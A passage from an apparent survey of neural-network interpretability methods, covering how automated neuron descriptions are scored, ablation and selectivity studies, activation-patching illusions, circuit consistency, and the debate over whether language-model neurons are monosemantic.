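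Finally, a researcher can test a description on new inputs written to fit it, which catches descriptions that are too broad. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* used this method on GPT-2 XL. For each description, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted it and put each into a sentence. Huang, Geiger and colleagues checked the sentences by hand and found more than 95 percent of them valid. A neuron described as responding to days of the week fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday". The researchers also searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron but didn't fit its description. The same neuron fired on a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

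Test inputs generated by a language model have their own bias, because the model tends to write short, typical sentences. A unit that fires only on long legal documents would seem in these tests to miss cases that it detects in practice.

### Scoring a written description

These procedures take a lot of work for one unit, and a large model has millions. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, therefore automated the whole process at OpenAI. GPT-4 read passages with a neuron's activation on each token and wrote a short description of what the neuron responded to. A language model then read only the description and some passages, and predicted the activation on each token, a step called *simulation*. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations:

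r = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √(Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(p − p̄)²)

Here a is the actual activation on a token, p is the predicted one, and a bar marks an average over all tokens. Suppose the description is "chess pieces and moves":

| | She | moved | her | knight | to | f3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Actual activation | 0 | 1 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 3 |
| Predicted activation | 0 | 4 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 5 |

The correlation is 0.94. Every nonzero prediction is too high, but this matters little because the score depends on the pattern of the activations, not their scale.

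Bills and colleagues produced descriptions for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL. According to OpenAI's summary of the work, scores improved when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its description based on the neuron's activations on them. GPT-4's descriptions were still worse than those written by people.

Only about 1,700 descriptions, or 0.6 percent, had simulation scores of 0.8 or higher. Huang and colleagues tested 300 of these, and their average F1 score was 0.56. Descriptions paired with random neurons scored 0, so GPT-4's descriptions contained some information about their neurons. The F1 score may somewhat understate their accuracy, because it counts any activation above zero as a firing, while the simulation score depends mostly on strong activations. All the descriptions in the sample had similarly high simulation scores, which helps explain the near-zero correlation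 between the two scores.

They attribute the disagreement to the passages used for the simulation score. There were ten per neuron: five with top activations and five random ones. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000", but its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". The description is wrong about one of the two years it names. If "2001" appears in 0.1 percent of passages, the chance that at least one of the five random passages contains it is about 0.5 percent. In the other 99.5 percent of cases, the score can't reveal the mistake.

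### Detection and fuzzing

In newer methods, the judge, usually a language model, often makes simpler predictions. In *detection*, the judge uses the description to predict which passages in a set activate the unit. In *fuzzing*, some tokens in the passages are marked, and the judge assesses whether they fit the description. These methods are cheap enough to use on whole dictionaries of latents. EleutherAI, a research organisation that develops an open-source version, estimated that interpreting 1.5 million GPT-2 latents would cost about $1,300 with Llama 3.1, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

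Detection scores are often a *balanced accuracy*, the average of the judge's accuracy on passages that activate the unit and its accuracy on passages that don't. If the second group is random text and the unit rarely fires, a high score is weak evidence for the description. For example, a unit might fire on exactly the 100 passages that discuss chess openings in a corpus of a million. The table assumes a perfect judge, so all the errors come from the description.

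| Description | Passages that fit it | Balanced accuracy against random text | Share of fitting passages that activate the unit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chess openings | 100 | 100% | 100% |
| Chess | 1,000 | 99.95% | 10% |
| Games | 10,000 | 99.5% | 1% |
| Hobbies | 100,000 | 95.0% | 0.1% |

"Hobbies" is a useless description of this unit, but its balanced accuracy is 95 percent because nine out of ten random passages have nothing to do with hobbies. Chess is so rare in random text that even a large test would barely separate "chess" from "chess openings". With 50 random passages, there is a 96 percent chance that none is about chess, in which case both descriptions get a perfect score. If the 50 passages were instead about chess but didn't activate the unit, the balanced accuracy of "chess" would fall to 50 percent, the same as guessing.

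### Scores that don't depend on the description

A judge could also score well without using the description if the way researchers build the test gives away the answers. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, looked for such clues in public test data, including fuzzing tests of GPT-2 latents on the website Neuronpedia. In passages that activate a latent, the software marks every token with at least 30 percent of the peak activation, which gives 1.9 marks on average. In the other passages, it marks a fixed number of tokens based on a more generous count of active tokens, which gives 3.6 marks on average.

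Chen showed that a rule could use this difference to classify passages by counting marks alone. Given the number of marks on the non-activating passages, the rule reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the descriptions. A version that used only the unlabelled marks still reached 0.905.

Simulation tests contained a different clue, the position of the peak activation. Neuronpedia's passages are 17 tokens long and centred on the peak, so 91.3 percent of the activating passages peak on the ninth token. Always predicting 1 for that token and 0 for the rest gave an average correlation of 0.732. When Chen cut passages at random positions instead, the same kind of rule scored 0.003.

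Judges may not use a shortcut even when one exists. When Chen changed the marks so that counting them no longer helped, the counting rule's accuracy fell to 0.499, but the accuracy of the judge Llama-3.1-70B hardly changed. Chen also didn't find that the shortcuts had put latents in the wrong order. Still, a balanced accuracy of 0.838 isn't, on its own, evidence for a description when a rule that ignores the description does better.

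A more informative comparison is to give the judge a description that belongs to a different unit. On passages from 49 latents, cut at random positions, the commercial model Jev achieved an average correlation of 0.331 using the right descriptions and 0.013 using shuffled ones. The open model Llama-3.1-8B achieved 0.194 and 0.019. The scores with the right descriptions are much lower than many published ones, but they depend almost entirely on having the right description.

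A simulation score can also combine the judge's ability to recognise which passages activate a unit with its ability to recognise which tokens within a passage do. For 400 GPT-2 XL neurons from OpenAI's data, GPT-4's simulations had an average correlation of 0.160. Predicting each passage's true average activation for every token in it would have scored 0.288. Although the comparison isn't fair, because nobody knows the true averages in advance, it shows that a simulation could beat GPT-4's score without locating any active tokens. Chen therefore recommends reporting the correlation within passages separately. Chen also recommends cutting passages at random positions, marking non-activating passages in the same way as activating ones, and reporting, beside every score, the score of the best rule that ignores the description.

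### How stable the scores are

A score would also be of little use if it changed whenever someone repeated the test. Van der Ben and colleagues measured this with the *intraclass correlation* (ICC):

ICC = variance between latents / (variance between latents + variance within latents)

The variance within latents is how much the same latent's score changes when one part of the procedure changes. An ICC of 1 means that each latent keeps its score, and an ICC near 0 means that one score says almost nothing about the next. The results for the small language model Pythia-160M were:

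| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Corpus | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Random draw of activating examples | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| Model that wrote the description | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Wording of the description | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 |

Rewording a description changed its fuzzing score but had little effect on its simulation and detection scores, which suggests that those two depend on the description's meaning. Drawing new examples changed all three scores a lot, even when the examples came from the same corpus.

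Averages over many latents were steadier. Across the four corpora, the mean detection score (an AUC, where guessing gives 0.5) stayed between 0.655 and 0.688, and the mean simulation score between 0.567 and 0.705. A low ICC could partly reflect latents that are about equally easy to describe, which would leave little variance between them to measure. Either way, a researcher who picks the ten best-described latents from one run has little reason to expect the same ten from another. The type of sparse autoencoder explained less of the variation in scores than these choices of procedure did.

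### Descriptions with several meanings

Most automated methods write one description per unit, which works badly for a polysemantic unit. If a neuron responds to lipstick and wild boars, a description of either misses half of its firings, and a phrase broad enough for both would fit far too much else. Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, developed a method that allows several descriptions:

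1. It selects 1,000 text excerpts spread evenly over the top 1 percent of the unit's activations.
2. It turns the excerpts into embeddings and sorts them into five groups.
3. A language model reads the 20 most activating excerpts in each group and describes what they have in common.

If a unit has only one meaning, the five descriptions should be similar. OpenAI's data had listed one GPT-2 XL neuron as possibly monosemantic, but its descriptions were about quantities, personal experiences and indefinite articles.

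Kopf and colleagues scored each description by having a language model write texts that fit it, then measuring how well the neuron's activation separated those texts from control texts. The table gives the average AUC for GPT-2 XL neurons. The last column uses descriptions taken from other neurons.

| | Right descriptions | Random descriptions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best of PRISM's five descriptions | 0.85 | 0.65 |
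| Average of PRISM's five descriptions | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| Single description by GPT-4 | 0.64 | Not reported |

PRISM's 0.85 is the score of its best description out of five, while the 0.64 comes from a single description. Picking the best of five raises the score even when all five are wrong, and random descriptions gained 0.13 this way. The rest of the improvement suggests that PRISM often finds at least one good description. Showing that a neuron has several meanings would require most of its descriptions to work, but their average score is about the same as that of GPT-4's single description. Some of the five groups may therefore be accidents of the clustering.

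PRISM did worse on sparse autoencoder latents, with a best-of-five score of 0.57 for GPT-2 Small and 0.54 for Gemma. Kopf and colleagues take this as evidence that neurons are easier to interpret than latents. The method may instead be better suited to neurons. It selects excerpts by their average activation over as many as 512 tokens, so it could miss a latent that fires strongly on a single word.

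The method also shares some of the limits of top-activating examples. It covers a wider range than the top 20, but still only the top 1 percent of one corpus. It describes only positive activations, so for the gated neurons of Llama 3.1, which Kopf and colleagues also tested, it leaves out the inputs that produce negative activations.

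## Testing what a unit does inside the network

Even a perfectly selective unit may have no effect on the output. Solinsky and Pakhomov removed certain sparse autoencoder latents from plural subjects such as "the men" in the small language model Pythia-70M, and the model produced singular verbs like "is" instead of "are". Other latents also marked plural nouns but had no effect on the verb. Only changing the activations can distinguish latents that affect the verb from those that merely accompany a plural noun.

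### Do selective units matter?

Morcos and colleagues started a dispute about this in 2018 when they set one unit at a time to zero in several image classifiers and compared the damage with the unit's class selectivity index. In a small network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095. In networks trained on CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so ablating the more selective units tended to do less damage. Most of this negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later ones showed no clear relationship. They concluded that studying highly selective units might be a misleading way to understand a network. But they measured selectivity only for whole classes, and noted that units selective for other features might behave differently.

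Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that ablating a unit can sharply lower accuracy on some classes while barely changing overall accuracy. They studied a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place and has a unit that responds to beds. Ablating this unit lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 percent, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and 15 on bedrooms. A loss of 23 points on one class in 365 lowers overall accuracy by only about 0.06 points. Ablating a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. For more than half of the units in the same layer, ablating the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points.

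Looking only at the worst-hit class exaggerates the damage somewhat, because some class will do badly by chance. With 200 test photographs per class, if an ablation changed a random tenth of the answers, half from right to wrong and half from wrong to right, the worst-hit of 365 classes would typically lose 6 or 7 points. Such random changes can't explain losses of 23 or 50 points. Zhou and colleagues also ablated random directions in the layer, which damaged the worst-hit classes less than ablating units did.

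Selectivity also helped to predict which class would be hit hardest. Given a unit's selectivity for each class, a simple classifier identified that class for 38 percent of units in networks it had not been trained on, compared with about 0.3 percent for random guessing.

The two sets of results are compatible because a unit can matter a great deal for recognizing one class, such as bedrooms, but have little effect on accuracy across all classes. Zhou and colleagues confirmed that ablating more selective units reduced overall accuracy less, but found that it reduced accuracy on the worst-hit class more.

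### Why ablating one unit at a time can mislead

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, point out that ablating a unit has little effect if other units carry the same information. Suppose units A and B both have an activation of 1 on photographs of beds, and a later unit fires if the sum of their activations is above a threshold. The table shows whether the later unit fires on these photographs.

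| Threshold | Nothing ablated | A ablated | B ablated | Both ablated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 1.5 | Yes | No | No | No |

When a researcher ablates one unit at a time, neither unit seems to matter with the lower threshold, while each seems responsible for the whole effect with the higher one. The units' activations, and therefore their selectivity, are the same in both cases.

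Ablating groups of units reveals some of this redundancy. For each class, Zhou and colleagues repeatedly ablated the unit whose loss most reduced accuracy on that class. Removing five units this way lowered the class's accuracy by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing randomly chosen units had a negligible effect. When they trained the layer with dropout, which randomly switches off half of the units at each training step, ablating single units lowered accuracy much less in the worst-affected classes. Dropout had apparently spread the information about each class over more units.

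Redundancy might also explain some conflicting results about language. Leavitt and Morcos mention a study by Donnelly and Roegiest, who ablated the well-known sentiment unit and found equivocal effects on performance. The unit can predict sentiment very well even if the network has the same information elsewhere.

### Training networks to be less selective

Ablation shows what happens when a trained network loses a unit it had during training. It can't show whether the network needed to learn selective units in the first place. To test this, Leavitt and Morcos added a term to the training loss:

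loss = classification loss − α × average selectivity index

A negative α penalises selectivity and a positive α rewards it. Penalising selectivity had surprisingly little cost:

| Network and dataset | Change in average selectivity | Change in accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 to 0.22 | 51.6% to 53.6% |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 to 0.12 | No significant change |
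| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | Reduced about 2.5 times | None |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | Reduced about 20 times | About −2 points |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | Reduced 10 times | About −1 point |

Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in all three networks. In ResNet18, accuracy fell to about 25 percent at the highest setting.

The penalty could in principle move selectivity from single units to other directions in activation space. Leavitt and Morcos therefore searched for the combinations of units with the highest selectivity. The selectivity of these combinations also fell as the penalty grew, except in the last two convolutional layers, where it barely changed. So the penalty mostly reduced selectivity instead of moving it to combinations of units.

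These experiments show that image classifiers can do well with much less selectivity than they normally learn, but an ordinary network may still use its selective units. The bed unit, for example, matters for recognising bedrooms in the network that has it, even if a network trained differently could recognise them without such a unit.

Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, offer a partial answer to why networks learn so much selectivity if they don't need it. They trained the image classifier ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 90 epochs (passes through the training data). Selectivity rose sharply in the first epoch, then fell over the next few in all but the last group of layers. In the early and middle layers, ablating selective units generally did more harm during those first epochs than later, though ablating random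 units did even more harm throughout. In the last group of layers, ablating selective units did more harm than ablating random ones.

They then penalised selectivity in the early and middle layers, starting at different times. A strong penalty clearly reduced the network's accuracy if it was applied from the start of training, but had little effect if it began after one to five epochs. Rewarding selectivity early on didn't help. Ranadive and colleagues conclude that many selective units in a trained network are left over from the start of training, when they were useful. It is still unclear why the network needs them then. One speculation is that the untrained network is nearly linear, so later layers can directly use crude class detectors that form in earlier ones.

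### One unit, four tests

A unit that matters may play different roles on different inputs. Four tests check for this, and an invented example shows how they work together. Suppose a classifier's last hidden layer has a *mixed unit* that responds to lipstick and wild boars, like neuron 1929 in ResNet-50. It sums the activations of two upstream units, one for red cylinders and one for dark bristles, and adds its own activation to the scores of the "lipstick" and "wild boar" classes. A cosmetics unit also adds to the lipstick score, a fur unit adds to the boar score, and the network chooses the class with the highest score.

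| Photograph | Red cylinder | Bristles | Mixed unit | Cosmetics | Fur | Lipstick score | Boar score | Best other class |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lipstick | 5 | 0 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 9 | 5 | Candle, 6 |
| Wild boar | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 4 | 5 | 9 | Hippopotamus, 6 |
| Red pencil box | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 | Pencil box, 12 |

*Ablation by context* means ablating the unit separately on each kind of input that activates it. Without the mixed unit, the lipstick score on the first photograph and the boar score on the second both fall from 9 to 4, so the network answers "candle" and "hippopotamus" instead. On the third, it still answers "pencil box". The unit therefore matters for both lipstick and boars, but its response to the pencil box doesn't affect the answer. Overall accuracy could hide these effects, because if the network has 1,000 equally common classes, losing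 two of them completely would lower accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. The test works only if the researcher separates the right contexts. Grouping all photographs of red objects together, for example, would mix cases where the unit matters with cases where it doesn't.

An *activation swap*, also called activation patching or an interchange intervention, replaces an activation on one input with its value on another. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) explains the method with two prompts, "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". A researcher runs the model on the Colosseum prompt but copies in part of its internal state from the Eiffel Tower prompt. If the model now outputs "Paris" instead of "Rome", the copied part matters for recalling where a landmark is.

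Copying the mixed unit's activation from the lipstick photograph into the boar photograph changes nothing, because the activation is 5 in both. Later computations therefore can't use this unit to tell lipstick from boars. If the researcher instead copies the 5 into a photograph of a teapot, where the unit's activation is 0, both the lipstick and boar scores rise by 5. The ablation test did not reveal this, because it showed only that removing the unit harms recognition of both classes.

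Swaps are harder to interpret when a unit carries several features. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) notes that a common way of scoring swaps assumes each variable has its own activations, which may not be true of real networks. A researcher who swapped the mixed unit's activation, trying to change only "lipstick", would also change "boar".

Researchers can also read a unit's effect from its *output vector* without running any inputs. The mixed unit's output weights are 1 for lipstick, 1 for wild boar, and 0 for every other class. In a language model, researchers can compare a neuron's output vector with the vectors for all the tokens to see which tokens the neuron directly promotes. This method covers contexts that nobody thought to test. A unit in the last hidden layer has only this direct effect. The output of a unit in an earlier layer also feeds into later units, which may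 amplify its effect, reverse it, or not respond to it.

The last test groups a unit's firings by the upstream units that caused them. In the example, the contributions are (5, 0) for the lipstick and the pencil box and (0, 5) for the boar, which gives two groups. This separates the lipstick from the boar, which the swap could not do. But it groups the pencil box with the lipstick, although ablation gives very different results for the two.

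Dreyer and colleagues sorted the images for neuron 1929 and others in this way and treated each group as a separate "virtual neuron". They assigned a new image to the group whose contributions were most similar to its own. The groups matched visual similarity better than groups based on the activations of the whole layer, probably because those activations also reflect irrelevant parts of a photograph. For example, one neuron responds to vegetation on the horizon. The layer's activations vary with aeroplanes or boats in the picture, but the contributions to this neuron depend much less on them.

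The method also supports the view that neuron 271, which responds to toy windmills and dogs' ears, detects triangular shapes, because the upstream contributions were similar for both, although CLIP separated them. For two other neurons, photographs of a single class (lacewings for one, buckeyes for the other) had such similar contributions that they formed their own group, which didn't match the visual themes. The researcher must also choose the number of groups, and two were too few for neuron 141, which seemed to respond to three things.

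The mixed unit thus responds to both lipstick and boars, but it adds the same amount to the same two class scores in either case. The cosmetics and fur units determine which class the network predicts. It would be wrong to describe the mixed unit as a lipstick detector, or to claim that it does one thing for lipstick and another for boars.

### Do the same units matter on every input?

A *circuit* is a set of connected units, or larger parts of a network, that together produce some behaviour. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested whether circuits stay the same across inputs. They used five language models and six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and science questions. Their main test had four steps:

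1. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they estimated how much every part of the model influenced the answer and kept the top 10 percent.
2. They defined the task's circuit as the parts kept for at least half of the examples.
3. They measured *reuse*, the average share of an example's top parts that belong to the task's circuit.
4. They ablated the circuit and compared the loss of accuracy with the average loss from ablating the other tasks' circuits. The difference is the *specificity gap*.

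They did this once with whole attention heads and MLP blocks as the parts, and once with individual MLP neurons.

| Parts | Median reuse | Specificity gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| MLP neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 points |

The large parts were nearly the same across examples, but also across tasks. Ablating the circuit for science questions harmed addition about as much as ablating the circuit for addition did. The neurons were much more specific to a task, but few of them recurred from one example to the next. In one model, Gemma-2-2B, sparse autoencoder latents were about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent.

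The 3.9 percent amounts to about 900 neurons, since the top 10 percent for an example is about 23,000 of the model's 229,376 neurons. If each example's neurons were a random tenth of the model, essentially none would recur in half of the examples. Ablating the recurring neurons reduced accuracy more than ablating the same number of random neurons, and the difference was about half of the model's original accuracy.

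Reuse also counts every neuron equally, even though many of the 23,000 probably have little influence and barely make the top 10 percent. Small changes in the influence estimates would move these neurons in or out of the circuit. A neuron can also keep the same meaning but matter only for some inputs. For example, a neuron that detects the digit 7 would be irrelevant to 12 + 34. Low reuse therefore shows that a neuron's importance depends on the input, but not that its meaning does.

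Circuits also depend on how researchers estimate influence. Li and Subramani used two methods and measured the overlap between circuits by intersection over union. For circuits of heads and MLP blocks, the overlap between the two methods on the same task was only 0.23, while the average overlap between two different tasks within one of the methods was 0.56. The contrast between neurons and larger parts appeared with both methods, so it is more reliable than any particular list of parts.

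### How scale can change an activation's effect

Scaling up a layer's activations can change how a network classifies an image, rather than only strengthening the features, even though the direction of the activation vector stays the same. Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) show this in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*. They took a layer's activations for a photograph of a cougar in the image classifier InceptionV1 and multiplied them all by the same number. With enough scaling, the network classified the image as a cheetah.

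This happens because ReLU units have thresholds. Suppose the cougar score equals an activation x, and the cheetah score is ReLU(2x − 6).

| x | Cougar score | Cheetah score | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | Cougar |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | Cougar |
| 8 | 8 | 10 | Cheetah |

The later unit for cheetahs is inactive at x = 2, starts to respond once x passes 3, and outweighs the cougar score once x passes 6. In a linear network without constants, scaling a layer would multiply all the later scores by the same factor, so the highest score would stay the highest.

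In a ReLU network, the thresholds of later units divide a layer's activation space into regions called *polytopes*. Within each region, the same later units are active, so the rest of the network multiplies the activations by fixed weights and adds constants. Crossing a boundary switches a later unit on or off and changes those effective weights. Black and colleagues argue that a direction can therefore have a clear meaning in one region and a different one elsewhere. Adjacent regions usually differ little, which is consistent with the cougar becoming another big cat rather than an unrelated object.

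Replacing directions with polytopes would be hard in practice because the number of polytopes grows exponentially with the number of neurons. The cougar result involves activations that may be far stronger than any real photograph produces, so it doesn't show that a unit's meaning changes over its normal range. It is a more direct warning about testing a feature by greatly amplifying it, since this may activate later units that never respond to the feature on real inputs.

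### States the network never produces

Ablation has the same problem, since the network may never produce the value the researcher chooses. Zero can be such a value, but using the unit's average instead is not necessarily safer. In the CIFAR-10 networks that Morcos and colleagues tested, setting units to their average did more damage than setting them to zero. One possible reason is that ReLU units are often exactly zero. A unit that is 10 on a tenth of inputs and 0 on the rest has an average of 1, a value it never takes.

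Swaps always use an activation from a real input, but they may combine it with other activations in a new way. If two neurons always have the same activation, changing only one creates a state that later layers never received in training. A large change in the output might then come from the new combination rather than from what the neuron normally does.

### Dormant pathways

Makelov and colleagues identified a less obvious way for swaps to mislead. Their smallest example is a network that returns its input x. It has three hidden units, with activations h = (x, 0, x), and its output is 2h₂ + h₃. Only h₃ carries the input to the output. The output does not depend on h₁, and h₂ is *dormant*, meaning that it is always 0 but would affect the output if it changed.

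Now suppose that a researcher runs the network on the input 1 and swaps in activations from the input 5:

| Run | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Input 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1 with h₃ swapped | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1 with the direction (0.71, 0.71, 0) swapped | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

In the last swap, the reading along the direction is 0.71 for the input 1 and 3.54 for the input 5, a difference of 2.83. The swap adds 2.83 × (0.71, 0.71, 0), or (2, 2, 0), to the activations. The difference comes entirely from h₁, which has no effect on the output, but adding it along the direction also activates h₂. The output becomes 5, as if the direction carried the input, although the network never normally uses h₂.

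Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in the language model GPT-2 Small. The model had to finish sentences about two people. In one, Mary and John go to a store and John then gives a bottle of milk to someone, so the right ending is "Mary". The swaps were meant to change the model's record of which name came first, so that it would favour "John" over "Mary". They used *distributed alignment search* (DAS), which trains a direction so that a swap along it changes the answer as intended. They looked for one direction in the hidden neurons of an MLP block and another in the residual stream. In the table, 0 percent means no change, and 100 percent means the model's average preference for "Mary" disappeared.

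| What they swapped | MLP block | Residual stream |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All the activations | −8% | 123.6% |
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

The disconnected part corresponds to h₁ in the small network. The MLP block has 3,072 hidden neurons but adds only a 768-dimensional vector to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activation space have no effect on the block's output. Removing the disconnected part of the direction learned in the MLP block eliminated most of that direction's effect, which suggests a dormant pathway. In the residual stream, most of the effect remained, so the direction learned there is a much better candidate for what the model uses.

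### Replies and a newer explanation

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition. They attribute the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the directions.

The three-unit network gives some support to the first objection. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating its hidden layer puts the supposedly illusory direction in the place of h₃ and makes the other two directions the disconnected and dormant ones. Which direction counts as "real" in that network is therefore arbitrary. They answer that a similar rotation in a real model would have to mix activations from separate components, such as an MLP block and the residual stream. They also expect such supposedly illusory directions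 in almost every MLP block between two components that communicate, and find it implausible that the model uses all of them.

*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) gives a more general explanation. If a researcher splits a layer's activations into orthogonal parts, the effects of swapping each part approximately add up to the effect of swapping the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if swapping the rest has an opposite effect. For example, if swapping the whole layer changes a score by 1 and swapping one direction changes it by 3, swapping everything else must change it by about −2. A larger effect therefore doesn't mean that the direction isolates the feature better.

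They found that DAS often picks such directions because its usual training objective keeps rewarding larger effects. On CausalGym, a benchmark for these methods, DAS typically scores two to three times as high as swapping the whole state. Most of the excess disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the objective, to match the effect the network itself produces. This supports Wu and colleagues' view that the training method is largely responsible, but also Makelov and colleagues' warning that a successful swap doesn't show where a network stores a feature.

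Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend comparing every learned effect with the effect of swapping the whole state. This would have raised suspicion about the MLP block in GPT-2, where the direction scored 46.7 percent and the whole block scored −8 percent. It would not reveal the illusion in the three-unit network, where both swaps change the output from 1 to 5. Removing the disconnected part does reveal it, because only h₂ remains, and swapping h₂ has no effect when it is 0 on both inputs.

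A neuron chosen in advance is less prone to this problem than a learned direction, because nobody has optimised the neuron to have a large effect. But other neurons may still cancel what it adds. If one neuron always adds a vector and another always subtracts it, swapping only the first changes the output, even though swapping both does not.

### Compensation by other units

Interventions can also make an important unit look unimportant. McGrath and colleagues, cited by Makelov and colleagues, found that some normally inactive components of language models become active when researchers ablate another component. These backups can partly restore the output, so the ablation seems to do little damage. This compensation differs from ordinary redundancy, where the copies are already active before the ablation.

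To detect compensation, researchers can hold all later units at their original activations during the ablation, which leaves only the unit's direct effect on the output. A large direct effect alongside a small total effect suggests that later units compensate. However, this method too creates a state that the network would never produce, and it hides any effect the unit has through those later units.

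Each test supports a different claim and leaves some errors undetected:

| Test | Claim it supports | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ablate a unit and measure overall accuracy | The trained network needs the unit for its average performance | Severe damage to a few classes |
| Ablate a unit in each context | The unit affects the output in that context | Copies and backups in other units, or contexts nobody separated |
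| Ablate a group of units | The group carries information that the rest of the network cannot replace | How the units in the group divide the work |
| Train with a penalty on selectivity | A network can learn the task with less selective units | An ordinary network's use of its selective units |
| Swap an activation between inputs | The difference between the two activations can change the output | Dormant pathways, or other features carried by the same unit |
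| Read the output vector | The unit directly promotes certain outputs | Effects through later layers |
| Group firings by upstream units | Different patterns activate the unit on different inputs | Whether those patterns belong to one feature |
| Compare circuits across inputs | The same units matter on many examples | Units with a constant meaning that matter only sometimes |
| Rescale an activation | The effect holds over a range of strengths | Whether real inputs ever produce those strengths |

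## Whether single neurons in large language models have one meaning

The researchers who argued in late 2026 for a return to neurons relied on several of these tests. Taken together, their case runs roughly like this:

1. The best-known evidence that neurons combine unrelated features came from a few old or small networks, and it has other explanations.
2. In current language models, a neuron that is strongly active usually has one reason to be, or a few related ones.
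3. A model's predictions depend mainly on its strong activations.
4. What a neuron adds to the residual stream usually concerns one concept.
5. A small set of neurons can account for a particular behaviour.
6. So researchers can study neurons directly instead of first training a second network to replace them.

Cammarata proposed the first two premises in an October essay, offered as a working hypothesis. Tigges and colleagues tested the second and third in November, and Shone and Dunlap tested the fourth later that month. Evidence for the fifth had already appeared in January. The conclusion is about what researchers can usefully study, so it could be true even if a fair number of neurons are polysemantic.

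### The car circuit in "Zoom In"

In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in the image classifier InceptionV1 that became the original example of superposition. They and four colleagues published it in the 2020 essay *Zoom In*. In it, a car feature seemed to spread into neurons that otherwise detected dogs. They thought these neurons stored the car feature in a form that later neurons could recover.

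A network can store information about cars in neurons that mainly detect dogs. Suppose a car adds 1 to each of ten dog neurons, while a dog adds 3 to just one of them. A later neuron that sums all ten gets 10 for a car and 3 for a dog, so a threshold of 5 would pick out the cars.

Cammarata now says that nothing in the network uses the combination, and that the circuit shows ordinary generalization and composition. Cammarata never saw another circuit of this kind and knows of no other published example.

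This deserves some weight because it comes from one of the people who found the circuit. But losing an example doesn't show that superposition is absent. The definition of superposition requires only that some decoder can recover the car, not that the network itself does so, so the car could still be in superposition with the dogs even if that serves no purpose.

### InceptionV1's last layer

Early researchers found almost no interpretable neurons in InceptionV1's last layer. Cammarata attributes this to the architecture, which made the later layers overflow, and to weak interpretability tools, which made the problem look worse. Cammarata reports that 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret with newer architectural features that help deep layers learn.

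A simple shortage of neurons can't have caused the polysemanticity, because the model's size and training data stayed the same. If there were too few neurons for the features in those images, the improved network should have been polysemantic too.

Cammarata also trained versions of the network across a 300-fold range of sizes. The neurons in the smallest versions covered broader categories. For example, a small network might have one neuron for many kinds of car, where a larger one has separate neurons for particular kinds. If a shortage of neurons makes networks combine unrelated features, the smallest versions should have had the most arbitrary mixtures instead.

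These are one researcher's judgements of legibility, and the evidence from other image networks is mixed. ResNet-50 is newer than InceptionV1 and has shortcut connections that help its deep layers learn, yet it contains the neuron that responds to lipstick and wild boars. Only a few hundred of the 2,048 neurons in that layer respond to two clearly distinct groups of images. This fits the claim that most neurons are coherent, but lipstick and boars are harder to explain as a broad category.

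### From "iy" to "do it yourself"

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to *recursive generalization*, in which a neuron acquires new responses during training that are related to those it already has. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron might call it polysemantic. When Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with its original architecture and tracked the least legible neurons, they too had expanded from their existing responses to related ones.

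Superposition and recursive generalization make different predictions about which features share a neuron. As Cammarata describes superposition, a network groups features only because they don't interfere. Many other groupings would have worked about as well, so the actual one reveals almost nothing. Under recursive generalization, each feature a neuron adds is related to something it already detected.

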